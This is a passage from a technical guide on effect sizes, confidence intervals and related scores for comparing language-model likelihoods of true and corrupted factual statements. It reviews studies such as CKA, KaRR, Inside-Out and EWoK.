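The paired effect size, $d_z$, keeps that benefit. It divides the mean gap by the standard deviation of the gaps:

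$$d_z = \frac{\bar{g}}{s_g} = \frac{0.4}{0.141} = 2.83$$

*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for psychologists, explains that the *z* stands for the difference between two measurements, *x* and *y*. This effect size corresponds to a paired t-test, which checks whether the mean gap differs from zero. For the six pairs, the paired test gives a t of 6.9 and a p-value of about 0.001. A test that ignores the pairing gives a t of 0.81 and a p-value of about 0.44, so it would not detect the effect.

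### How the two effect sizes are related

The link between d and $d_z$ is the correlation *r* between the true and corrupted scores. For any two sets of paired scores, the variance of the gaps is

$$s_g^2 = s_+^2 + s_-^2 - 2r\,s_+ s_-$$

If both sets have the same standard deviation *s*, this simplifies to 2*s*²(1 − *r*). Dividing the mean gap by the square root of that expression gives

$$d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

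With a correlation of 0.5, the two effect sizes are equal. With 0.9, $d_z$ is 2.2 times as large as d, and with 0.99 it is about seven times as large. Minimal pairs should have high correlations, because the two statements share nearly all their words.

When *r* is close to 1, the simplified formula is sensitive to small differences between the two standard deviations. In the six-pair example, *r* is 0.989 and the standard deviations are 0.83 and 0.89, so the formula gives 3.15 instead of 2.83. It is better to calculate $d_z$ from the gaps themselves and use the formula only for published results that do not include them.

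Psychologists face the same choice when they test each person under two conditions. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* gives a made-up example in which ten people recognise words after a related or an unrelated word. Their mean reaction times are 649 and 666 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 52.2 and 57.2. The differences within each person have a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 17.7. These figures give a d of 0.31 and a $d_z$ of 0.96. Nine of the ten people respond faster after the related word, but d is smaller because the standard deviation it uses includes the variation between people, some of whom are much slower than others in both conditions.

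That paper says that having several effect sizes for such designs causes much confusion. *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?*, a study of how people associate words with colours, avoids the problem by reporting two where it can. One is $d_z$, and the other divides the mean difference by the average of the two standard deviations. For the six pairs, the second is 0.47, the same as d.

Cohen's d is the right effect size for judging how well likelihood would separate true statements from false ones when nobody knows which true statement goes with which false one. Someone who wants to flag doubtful claims in a document faces this problem, because the claims come without corrected versions. The paired effect size measures how consistently a model assigns a higher likelihood to the true version of a statement than to the corrupted one, which is closer to showing what the model has stored.

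Each also converts to a different percentage. Cohen's d gives the AUC, as above, while $d_z$ gives the chance that a true statement scores higher than its own corrupted version, which is Φ($d_z$) if the gaps follow a normal distribution. For the six pairs, that chance is 99.8%, compared with an AUC of 63%. The term "common language effect size" can be confusing because it is used for both percentages. Krestnikov equates it with pair accuracy, which corresponds to $d_z$, but psychologists also use it for the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of another, which corresponds to d.

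### What changes each number

The next table starts from the six pairs and changes one thing at a time. In the rows that alter the gaps, only the corrupted scores change. In the rows that add pairs, the six new pairs have the same gaps as the original six, but all their scores are lower by a fixed amount, as they might be for a topic full of rare names.

| Change | Mean gap | d | $d_z$ | Pair accuracy |
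|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.40 | 0.47 | 2.83 | 100% |
| Six more pairs, 2 nats lower | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 100% |
| Six more pairs, 4 nats lower | 0.40 | 0.18 | 2.97 | 100% |
| Every gap ten times smaller | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2.83 | 100% |
| Gaps alternate between 0.9 and −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 50% |
| Gaps alternate between 0.39 and 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 36.5 | 100% |

Adding a second topic cuts d from 0.47 to 0.30 or 0.18, although the average gap between true and corrupted statements is exactly the same as before. ($d_z$ rises slightly only because the variance formula divides by one less than the number of pairs.) A d from a test of capitals therefore can't safely be compared with one from a test that mixes capitals, chemistry and sport, because the mixed test can give a lower value even if the model knows all three subjects equally well.

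If the facts are labelled by topic or relation, a simple remedy is to calculate d within each topic and average the results, which again gives 0.47 for both enlarged sets. This removes differences between topics but not those between facts on the same topic, so a list of capitals that runs from Paris to Ngerulmud will still have a wide spread.

The fourth row shows a weakness of $d_z$. When all the gaps shrink by the same factor, their standard deviation shrinks by that factor too, so $d_z$ does not change. A model that assigns true statements a slightly but consistently higher likelihood can therefore get the same $d_z$ as one that assigns them a much higher likelihood. Here d and the mean gap are more informative.

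In the fifth row, the model strongly prefers the true version of three facts and slightly prefers the false version of the other three. The mean gap is still 0.40 and d is still 0.41, even though the model fails on half the facts. The failures show up as a drop in $d_z$ and pair accuracy. A researcher therefore cannot use d alone to determine how many facts a model has stored.

The effect size can also depend on the choice of score. Converting average log-likelihoods into probabilities, as *LUMOS* does, leaves AUC and pair accuracy unchanged. For the six pairs, it barely changes d, from 0.47 to 0.46, but it lowers $d_z$ from 2.83 to 1.26, because pair 1 has the highest probabilities and its gap becomes much larger than the others. Papers that report either effect size should therefore state which score was used to compute it.

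### When the spread is close to zero

Both effect sizes become very large when their denominator approaches zero. In the last row of the table, the gaps are almost identical, so $d_z$ reaches 36.5 with no increase in the mean gap. The same can happen to d if all the statements follow one template and contain equally common names. Suppose the true statements average −3.20, the corrupted ones average −3.24, and both have a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d is 2, although each token of the true statements is only about 4% more probable. A very high value is a reason to check the standard deviation before concluding anything about what the model knows.

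An extremely large d is also a reason to check the calculation. Dwivedi and Soni tested whether worked examples in the prompt help models sort 200 news articles by topic. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.525 without examples and 0.866 with two, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they report a d of 10.98 for the improvement. They attribute the extreme value partly to near-zero variance in the results without examples, and advise readers not to treat it as precise.

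The paper's other figures suggest a different cause. A difference of 0.341 and a d of 10.98 imply a pooled standard deviation of 0.031. The 95% confidence interval for the score without examples runs from 0.461 to 0.589, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.033. A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average, and for 200 articles it is about 14 times smaller (the square root of 200) than the standard deviation of the individual results.

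Gemini Flash Lite, another model in the same paper, has a reported d of 1.70. With 200 articles in each condition, that would give a t of 17 and a p-value far below any usual threshold, but Dwivedi and Soni's own significance test gave a p-value of 0.23. Dividing 1.70 by the square root of 200 gives a d of 0.12 and a t of 1.2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.23. They therefore very probably divided by a standard error instead of a standard deviation when they calculated d. The same correction reduces the d of 10.98 to about 0.8, which is still large by Cohen's labels but not extraordinary.

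The same mistake is easy to make with log-likelihoods, since many programs print both quantities. It produces a "d" that grows with the number of statements, which an effect size should not do. Readers can usually detect the mistake by multiplying the reported d by √(*n*/2) and comparing the result with the reported t or p-value.

### Uses of d in published work

No published study appears to report Cohen's d for the log-likelihoods of true statements and their corrupted versions. Researchers who compare such likelihoods mostly report pair accuracy, AUC or the raw gap. In 2026, Katz listed comparing "Paris", "London" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is" as future work, although FACTOR and BEAR had already tested facts in a similar way.

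The closest use of d is in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), which measures how well models predict people's answers in tasks about understanding computer programs. It adds up the negative log-likelihoods of the tokens in each answer and uses d to report the effect of changing the prompt. The answers are the same kind of text throughout, so d compares prompts rather than true and false statements.

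The study then subtracts one d from another to estimate how much each source of information in the prompt contributes. The same step can mislead when applied to true and corrupted statements, because each d is divided by its own standard deviation. If a model's mean gap rises from 0.4 to 0.5 nats while its pooled standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.0, d stays at 0.5 and the subtraction gives zero, even though the gap has grown by a quarter.

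Other work on language models applies d to related quantities. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* uses it to compare the probability that models assign to the correct answer when they fail and when they succeed. The values are negative because the probability is lower in the failures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses d to compare the output of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, under two kinds of feedback. Both papers use the pooled standard deviation, so the formula is the same as the one for true and corrupted statements, but their values do not show what counts as large in a likelihood test.

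Researchers who use d for minimal pairs therefore have to produce their own points of comparison, which can come from the controls described above (invented names and earlier models). Suppose a set of real facts gives a d of 0.47. If the same sentences with invented names give 0.40, most of the separation comes from the wording or the answers, but if they give 0.05, stored facts are a much more likely explanation. The real and invented names should be similarly varied, because a wider spread in either set would lower its d. Readers can calculate d and $d_z$ themselves if researchers publish the mean gap, both standard deviations and the correlation within pairs.

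## Uncertainty and other ways to summarise the contrast

A d of 0.47 could easily be an accident of which facts the researcher picked if it comes from six pairs, but much less easily if it comes from 6,000. An interval shows this difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen set. On this view, an interval for d indicates how far the value might move if the researcher drew another set of facts of the same kind. It does not account for badly made pairs. If ten thousand false statements all ended in "quickly", the interval would be very narrow, but d would still mean little.

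### Correcting d in small samples

Cohen's d tends to come out too high in small samples. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* therefore recommends Hedges' g, which shrinks it slightly:

$$g = d\left(1 - \frac{3}{4m - 1}\right)$$

Here *m* is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate the standard deviation. For two lists of six scores, *m* is 6 + 6 − 2 = 10. The factor is then 0.923, which lowers the value in the six-pair example from 0.47 to 0.43.

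*A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) sets *m* to the number of pairs minus one for a paired sample. That lowers $d_z$ from 2.83 to 2.38. There is a case for using the same *m* for d, because the true and corrupted scores rise and fall together. That would give a d of 0.39. With 100 pairs or more, either choice lowers d by less than 1%.

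### An interval for d

*In-Context Neurofeedback* gives a common formula for the standard error of d, which suits two independent groups:

$$SE_d = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_-}{n_+ n_-} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_+ + n_-)}}$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of d. For the six pairs, it runs from −0.68 to 1.61.

This is too pessimistic for minimal pairs, because the formula treats the two lists as unrelated. An approximation that keeps the pairing uses $d_z$ and the correlation *r* between the true and corrupted scores:

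$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx d\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n\,d_z^2} + \frac{1 + r^2}{4(n-1)}}$$

The first term comes from uncertainty about the mean gap, and the second from uncertainty about the pooled standard deviation. For 500 pairs with the same means, spreads and correlation as the six pairs, the first formula gives an interval from 0.34 to 0.59, and the second gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.50.

The paired formula assumes roughly normal scores. The bootstrap avoids that assumption by drawing new samples from the data:

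1. Draw as many facts as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some facts appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each fact drawn, take the true statement and all its corrupted versions.
3. Calculate d from these statements.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

If one draw from the six pairs picks pairs 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 6, d is 0.59. Six pairs are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the procedure works well with hundreds. The same draws can be used to compute intervals for $d_z$, pair accuracy and AUC. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a plain average, and the standard error of the mean gap can be calculated as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by √*n*. The bootstrap is more useful for Cohen's d because d is a ratio of two estimates.

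### Why whole facts

Four false birthplaces for Marie Curie do not provide four independent pieces of evidence. If the model has stored her birthplace well, all four gaps will tend to be large. When every fact has *k* corruptions and the gaps for one fact have a correlation of *ρ*, treating them as independent makes the standard error of the mean gap too small by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

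With four corruptions and a correlation of 0.6, the factor is 1.67. A test of 100 facts then has 400 gaps, but they provide only about as much information as 143 independent gaps.

Miller measured the same effect in ordinary question sets. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one for DROP, which has many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times for MGSM, which includes each question in several languages. For RACE-H, another reading test, the factor was only 1.10. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

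Some facts also depend on each other. If the corrupted statements swap Curie's and Schrödinger's birthplaces to cancel the effect of word frequency, each sample should include both facts or neither.

Resampling facts does not account for the choice of template. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) modelled the effects of questions and templates separately. The standard deviation between templates was 1.04 to 1.49 on the log-odds scale, depending on the model and the statistical assumptions. A template one standard deviation better than average therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 3 to 4. Reporting d for each template shows how large this effect is in a given test.

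A researcher who wants to generalise to new kinds of fact should resample whole relations, such as birthplaces or capitals. With only a few relations, the bootstrap interval will probably be too narrow. *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials* found this problem in simulations of medical trials, where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, though coverage improved as the number of clusters grew.

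### Comparing two models

When two models score the same facts, many of the facts are usually easy for both or hard for both. To account for this shared difficulty, the researcher draws one sample of facts for both models instead of a separate sample for each, then calculates d for each model and records the difference. Repeating this 10,000 times gives an interval for the difference.

The gain can decide the result. For two estimates with standard errors $SE_A$ and $SE_B$ and a correlation of *c*, the standard error of the difference is

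$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2c\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Suppose model A has a d of 0.50 and model B 0.44, each with a standard error of 0.03. Their separate intervals overlap. If the estimates were independent, the interval for the difference would run from −0.02 to 0.14. With a correlation of 0.8, it runs from 0.02 to 0.10, which excludes zero. Comparing the models' mean gaps in the same way is also sensible, because each model's d has its own denominator.

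Comparing many models also produces false differences, because some pairs will differ by chance. Twenty checkpoints of one model, for example, form 190 pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four models with no real differences between them. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19.2% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4.2%. On real results for six models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three did afterwards.

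### Other summaries of the same scores

In the table, **1**(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ties count as one half in pair accuracy and AUC.

| Summary | Formula | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}(g_i > 0)$ | The direction of each gap | The size of the gaps |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank statistic | $W^+ = \sum_{g_i > 0} R_i$ | The direction of the gaps and their order by size | Their exact sizes |
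| AUC | $\frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i,j} \mathbf{1}(A_i^+ > A_j^-)$ | The order of all the scores | The pairing and the distances |
| Cliff's delta | $2\,\text{AUC} - 1$ | The same as AUC | The same as AUC |
| Hit@k | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}(\text{rank}_i \le k)$ | How the true answer fares against many others | The distances between candidates |

**Pair accuracy** needs care when it is close to 0% or 100%. The usual standard error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is zero for the six pairs because the model gets them all right. The Wilson interval runs from 61% to 100%. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes this interval in a free program for comparing models. McNemar's test can compare two models' pair accuracies using only the facts that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If model A alone is right on 40 facts and model B alone on 20, the p-value is about 0.01, however many facts both get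 right.

**The paired Wilcoxon test** ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. In the six pairs, every gap is positive, so the sum is 21, the maximum. If true and corrupted statements were interchangeable, each gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative. All six would then have the same sign in 2 of the 64 possible patterns, which gives a p-value of 0.03.

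The test can detect a difference that pair accuracy misses. If three gaps are 0.9 and three are −0.1, pair accuracy is 50%, but the ranks of the positive gaps add up to 15 and those of the negative gaps to 6.

**AUC and Cliff's delta** contain the same information on different scales. Cliff's delta runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no separation. For the six pairs, the AUC of 0.625 corresponds to a Cliff's delta of 0.25.

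Their main advantage over d is that extreme scores affect them less. Suppose a very unusual name in pair 5 lowers both of the pair's scores by 10 nats per token. Then d falls from 0.47 to 0.08, while the AUC does not change.

Leinonen and Denny (2026) used Cliff's delta in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, a study of whether a language model can recognise AI-written student work. The detector gave ten estimates of how likely each text was to be AI-written, and Leinonen and Denny averaged them so that each text counted once. Scores for facts with several corruptions need to be averaged in the same way, so that each fact counts once. Cliff's delta was −0.841 for reflective essays, so an AI-written essay scored higher than a student's in about 92% of comparisons. This share fell to about 57% when the prompt for the essays asked for typos and informal language.

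### Ranking the true answer among many candidates

A ranking test, such as BEAR, compares the true answer with a whole list of alternatives. Hit@1 is the share of facts for which the true answer comes first, and Hit@10 is the share for which it is in the top ten. Hit@1 is a much harder standard than pair accuracy. If a model scored the true answer above a false one in 90% of pairs, and the results were independent, it would score the true answer above all 20 false answers only 12% of the time. The real share is probably higher, because when a model has stored a fact well, the true answer tends to score above all the alternatives. Ranking results therefore mean little unless we know how many candidates there were and how they were chosen.

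Long lists of answers also take a long time to score. Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Cosine Similarity as Logits?* that BEAR's method would take about 330 days to test the smallest GPT-2 model on a database with 93,003 queries and 40,943 candidate answers, because the model has to score every combination of query and candidate. Their alternative, DEER, took 16 minutes because it converts each query and each candidate into a vector once and then compares the vectors. DEER also removed a bias towards short names. The correlation between an answer's length in tokens and its rank fell from 0.61 in BEAR, where longer answers ranked worse, to 0.005 in DEER.

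DEER does not measure likelihood, though, and can give different results from methods that do. In one test of OPT-6.7B, DEER ranked the correct answer first for 9% of queries, compared with 22% for LAMA's token probabilities.

### Contrastive knowledge assessment

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, changed the relation instead of the answer. Their score, contrastive knowledge assessment or CKA, measures how much more probable an answer *o* is after a subject *s* and the correct relation *r* than after the same subject and wrong relations *r*′:

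$$\text{CKA}(s, r, o) = \frac{P(o \mid s, r) + \alpha}{\mathbb{E}_{r'}\left[P(o \mid s, r')\right] + \alpha}$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the wrong relations. Suppose "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.2 after "Marie Curie was born in", and 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 after "died in", "was married in" and "is buried in". The average of the last three is 0.02, so CKA is 10 if *α* is zero. With a single wrong relation and no smoothing, the logarithm of CKA is the answer's log-likelihood after the true relation minus its log-likelihood after the wrong one.

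The constant *α* prevents tiny probabilities from producing large ratios. Probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred million have a ratio of 100, but with an *α* of 0.001 the score is 1.001.

Dong and colleagues wanted to avoid two faults of ranking. First, a question may have several correct answers. When asked which country borders Germany, their model ranked France, Russia and Austria above the Czech Republic, so a ranking test marked the fact about the Czech Republic as unknown. CKA gave that fact a score of 4.45. Second, a name can trigger an associated word regardless of the sentence's meaning. The model completed both "Adi Shankara is affiliated with the" and "Adi Shankara is against the" with "Hindu". Ranking counted the first as knowledge, but CKA gave it a score of 0.98.

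They counted a fact as false if it scored below 1, using three handwritten wrong relations for each correct one. By this measure, T5-base, a model from 2019, got 51.34% of 1,000 facts wrong, and the larger T5-large got 45.04% wrong. Some of the facts that scored above 1 may also be unknown to the model, because a model with no information about a fact will still score above or below 1 depending on the wording.

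Changing the relation also doesn't correct for guesses based on the subject's name. A model may give "French" as the native language of the actor Jean Marais because his name sounds French. Statements with the wrong relation still contain his name, but a language no longer fits as the answer, so the ratio can be high even if the model has stored nothing about him.

### KaRR

A second score deals with this by changing the subject as well. Dong, Xu and colleagues introduced the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, or KaRR, in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023). It combines two ratios:

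$$\text{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)}, \qquad \text{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}, \qquad \text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\text{KaRR}_r \cdot \text{KaRR}_s}$$

The first ratio measures how much the relation raises the answer's probability, and the second measures how much the subject raises it. Suppose "Warsaw" has a probability of 0.2 given both Curie's name and the relation, 0.002 given her name alone, and 0.01 after "was born in" for people in general. The ratios are then 100 and 20, and KaRR is √2000, or about 45. The logarithm of the second ratio is the PMI score from the earlier example, 3.0.

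KaRR also adds up different wordings. The probability in the numerator is

$$P(o \mid s, r) = \sum_k P(\beta_k \mid s, r) \sum_j P_M(\gamma_j \mid s, r, \beta_k)\,P(o \mid \gamma_j)$$

Each *β* is one way of writing the subject and relation, each *γ* is one name for the answer, and $P_M$ is the model's probability. The last factor allows for names that could refer to more than one thing. Suppose the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.20 and "Warszawa" 0.01 after "Marie Curie was born in", and gives them 0.08 and 0.05 after "Maria Skłodowska's birthplace is". If the prompts have equal weight and both names refer only to the Polish capital, the total is (0.21 + 0.13)/2 = 0.17.

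Dong, Xu and colleagues applied KaRR to 10,691 facts covering 600 relations. They counted a fact as known if its score exceeded 22. They chose this threshold so that the share of facts known to GPT2-XL matched human judgements on a sample of 200. A model's overall score is the percentage of facts above the threshold.

| Model | Facts counted as known (%) |
|---|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 12.27 |
| LLaMA 13B | 13.86 |
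| Alpaca 13B | 8.24 |
| Vicuna 13B | 19.50 |
| LLaMA 65B | 14.56 |
| OPT 175B | 23.06 |

Alpaca and Vicuna are instruction-trained versions of LLaMA, so instruction training lowered the score in one case and raised it in the other.

To check the method, people wrote prompts for 410 facts and rated GPT2-XL's answers. KaRR's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with these ratings, higher than the alternatives. Averaging the answer's probability over several prompts reached 0.32, and checking whether the top answer was correct reached 0.17. Averaging did better than KaRR in another test, which replaced true answers with common false ones. KaRR counted 1.94% of the false facts as known, and averaging counted none.

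The fixed threshold is a weakness because a well-known fact with a common answer can fail to reach it. Suppose a model answers "English" for the native language of 30% of people. Even if the model is certain that one person's native language is English, the subject ratio cannot exceed 3.3, so the relation ratio would have to exceed 145 for KaRR to reach 22.

### What researchers use now

The CKA and KaRR results are useful as history, but the models tested are long out of date. Recent work mostly uses simpler summaries with error bars. For example, Popa and colleagues reported pair accuracy for Romanian grammar with 95% bootstrap intervals over items and training runs. The Romanian model RoGPT2 scored 90%, with an interval from 88.2% to 92.5%.

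For facts, Srey and colleagues reported AUCs with standard errors for Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 models. Like CKA, their method keeps the scored text fixed and changes what comes before it. Averaging over five pairs of introductions instead of using one raised the mean AUC across eight languages from 0.673 to 0.689. Dividing by the number of tokens made almost no difference.

### What to report

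This table lists what readers need, with an invented test as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and scoring rule | A named base model; average log-likelihood per token over the whole statement |
| Type of corruption | Birthplace replaced by another city in the same country |
| Number of facts and corruptions | 500 facts, one corruption each, one template |
| Mean gap | 0.40 nats per token (0.37 to 0.43) |
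| Cohen's d | 0.47 (0.43 to 0.51) |
| Paired effect size, $d_z$ | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.42) |
| Pair accuracy | 90% (87% to 92%) |
| Method for the intervals | 95% bootstrap, resampling whole facts |

The list includes the mean gap because readers should interpret an effect in its original units where possible, as Caldwell and Vigotsky advise. Researchers should also publish every statement's score. When Chandrahas reanalysed a published comparison of nine models, only their overall accuracies were public, so he had to use a weaker test that ignored which questions each model got right.

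## What likelihood contrasts find that generated answers miss

A likelihood contrast takes more preparation than a question, so it is worth running only if it detects facts that a model's answers do not show. Several studies that compared the two approaches on the same models mostly found that answers understate what a model has stored, but likelihoods can understate it too.

### Correct answers that never appear in 1,000 samples

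In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks possible answers. They pair every correct answer to a question with every plausible wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, which is the pair accuracy for that question. For example, two correct wordings and four wrong answers give eight pairs.

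The definition works with any score, which let them compare several. Three of their scores are external, meaning that they use only the model's output probabilities:

- the likelihood of the answer after the question
- the same likelihood averaged over tokens, as a geometric mean
- the probability of the word "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct.

The internal score came from a probe of the model's internal activity, trained on other questions. Token likelihood therefore counts as external knowledge here, and hidden knowledge is whatever the probe detects beyond what token likelihood shows.

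Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They chose these relations because each question has one answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers and generated one greedy answer by always taking the most likely next token. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong. For 64% of the questions, the database's answer was not among these, so the researchers added it manually.

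The probe ranked answers better than every external method did, for all three models and all four relations. On average, it scored 40% higher than the best external method. The difference was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Comparing likelihoods cannot reveal these facts, because the likelihood of an answer is the chance that the model generates it. If the correct answer had been more likely than every sampled wrong one, it would almost certainly have appeared in 1,000 attempts.

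One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Likelihood | Average over tokens | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
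| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Averaging makes the ranking slightly worse. "BMW Group" has more tokens than "Volvo", and averaging lifts it from well below "Volvo" to just above it.

The choice of wrong answers probably explains part of the probe's lead. The model generated nearly all of them, so they tend to have high likelihoods, while the correct answers added by hand have low ones. This selection hurts likelihood much more than it hurts the probe. A minimal pair whose wrong answer was an arbitrary manufacturer would be far easier. The 40% gap between likelihood and the probe therefore applies to wrong answers that the model tends to generate, and it could be smaller for ones that a researcher chose independently.

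Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples. Greedy answers were right 21.2% of the time, the answer with the highest likelihood 22.3%, and the one with the highest probe score 23.7%. The probe's figure rose to 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates. So likelihood gives almost the same top answer as ordinary generation, but it also shows how the lower answers rank, such as whether a model that wrongly scores BMW highest still scores Volvo above Stellantis.

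### Likelihoods against prompted judgements

Likelihoods have a clearer advantage over asking a model to judge a sentence. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using the base and instruction-trained versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. The paper is a later version of *Comparing Plausibility Estimates in Base and Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models*. Its sentences describe everyday events, so the test concerns general knowledge of the world, not particular facts.

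In the hardest set, the researchers made a sentence less plausible by swapping the two people in it, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". The table shows Mistral's accuracy with likelihoods and with four prompts.

| Method | Base | Instruction-trained | Chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum of log-likelihoods | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| "Which sentence is more plausible?" | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
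| Yes or no, after a definition of "plausible" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no, without a definition | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

For the instruction-trained model, the best prompt gave higher accuracy than likelihood, but small changes to the question removed that advantage. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with all four prompts, although their likelihoods gave accuracies of 0.71 to 0.79 on the same sentences. A researcher who had only prompted Falcon would have wrongly concluded that it could not tell the two sentences apart.

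Kauf and colleagues found that instruction training usually made little difference to the likelihood results. Across three models and three sets of sentences, the largest change was a drop in Mistral's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.73, and MPT's accuracies did not change. This is weaker evidence for preferring base models than the fall in AUC that Srey and colleagues found for factual claims.

How one computes the likelihood can matter as much as the choice between likelihoods and prompts. In another experiment, the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" followed either a sentence about a girl dressed as a canary or one about a cute child. When Kauf and colleagues scored only the word "beak", models gave it a higher likelihood after the canary sentence in 90% to 99% of such items. When they scored the whole sentence, the share fell to between 76% and 84%. Once the odd word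 has appeared, a model adjusts its predictions, and the words that follow can become as likely as in the sensible version, or likelier. If a statement continues long after the changed detail, scoring all of it can therefore hide a contrast that is clear when only the detail is scored.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* extended the comparison to 20 models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and 11 areas of everyday knowledge. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. The two possible conclusions are that the piano is now to Ali's right or to Ali's left. A model gets full marks if each conclusion has a higher likelihood after the matching context than after the other one. Each comparison scores the same sentence twice, so how likely that sentence is in general does not affect the result.

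The best model, an instruction-trained Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, compared with 95% for people. On average, the models scored 86% on social interactions but only 62% on spatial relations, where people scored 96%. All these models are over two years old, so these gaps are weak evidence of how current models compare with people.

The researchers also asked the models to rate each combination from 1 to 5, or to choose the better context. They included two worked examples and allowed only valid answers, but comparing likelihoods still worked better in nearly all cases. Many models gave every item the same rating, and the main scoring rule gave half credit for ties. Without that credit, Llama 3 70B scored 59% by ratings and 78% by likelihood, while MPT-7B scored 2% and 73%. Answering "1" to everything doesn't show what a model knows, so only the 73% is evidence of MPT-7B's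 knowledge, and the 2% reflects how it uses the rating scale.

These results seem to conflict with *Inside-Out*, where asking the model whether an answer was correct beat likelihood in every setting. The format cannot explain the conflict, because most of Kauf and colleagues' prompts also compared the probabilities of fixed replies. The models in *Inside-Out* were mostly newer and may follow such prompts better. Its wrong answers also came from the model's own high-probability outputs, which puts likelihood at a greater disadvantage than asking about correctness.

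### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A large likelihood gap can also come from very general knowledge. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested MPT, GPT-J, GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT. The table shows their average accuracy.

| Sentences compared | Pairs | Models | People |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Possible and impossible: "The teacher bought the laptop" / the same nouns exchanged | 128 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
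| Likely and unlikely: "The actor won the award / battle" | 395 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Likely and unlikely: "The cop is arresting the criminal" / the same nouns exchanged | 38 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely: "The nanny tutored the boy" / the same nouns exchanged | 129 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

The paper also reports results for much simpler systems. A small neural network trained on about a million words scored 80% on the possible and impossible events but was at chance on pairs like the nanny and the boy. Evidently, learning that laptops don't buy things takes little training. Performance on the nanny pairs improved steadily with model size, whereas even the smallest models were good at ruling out impossible events.

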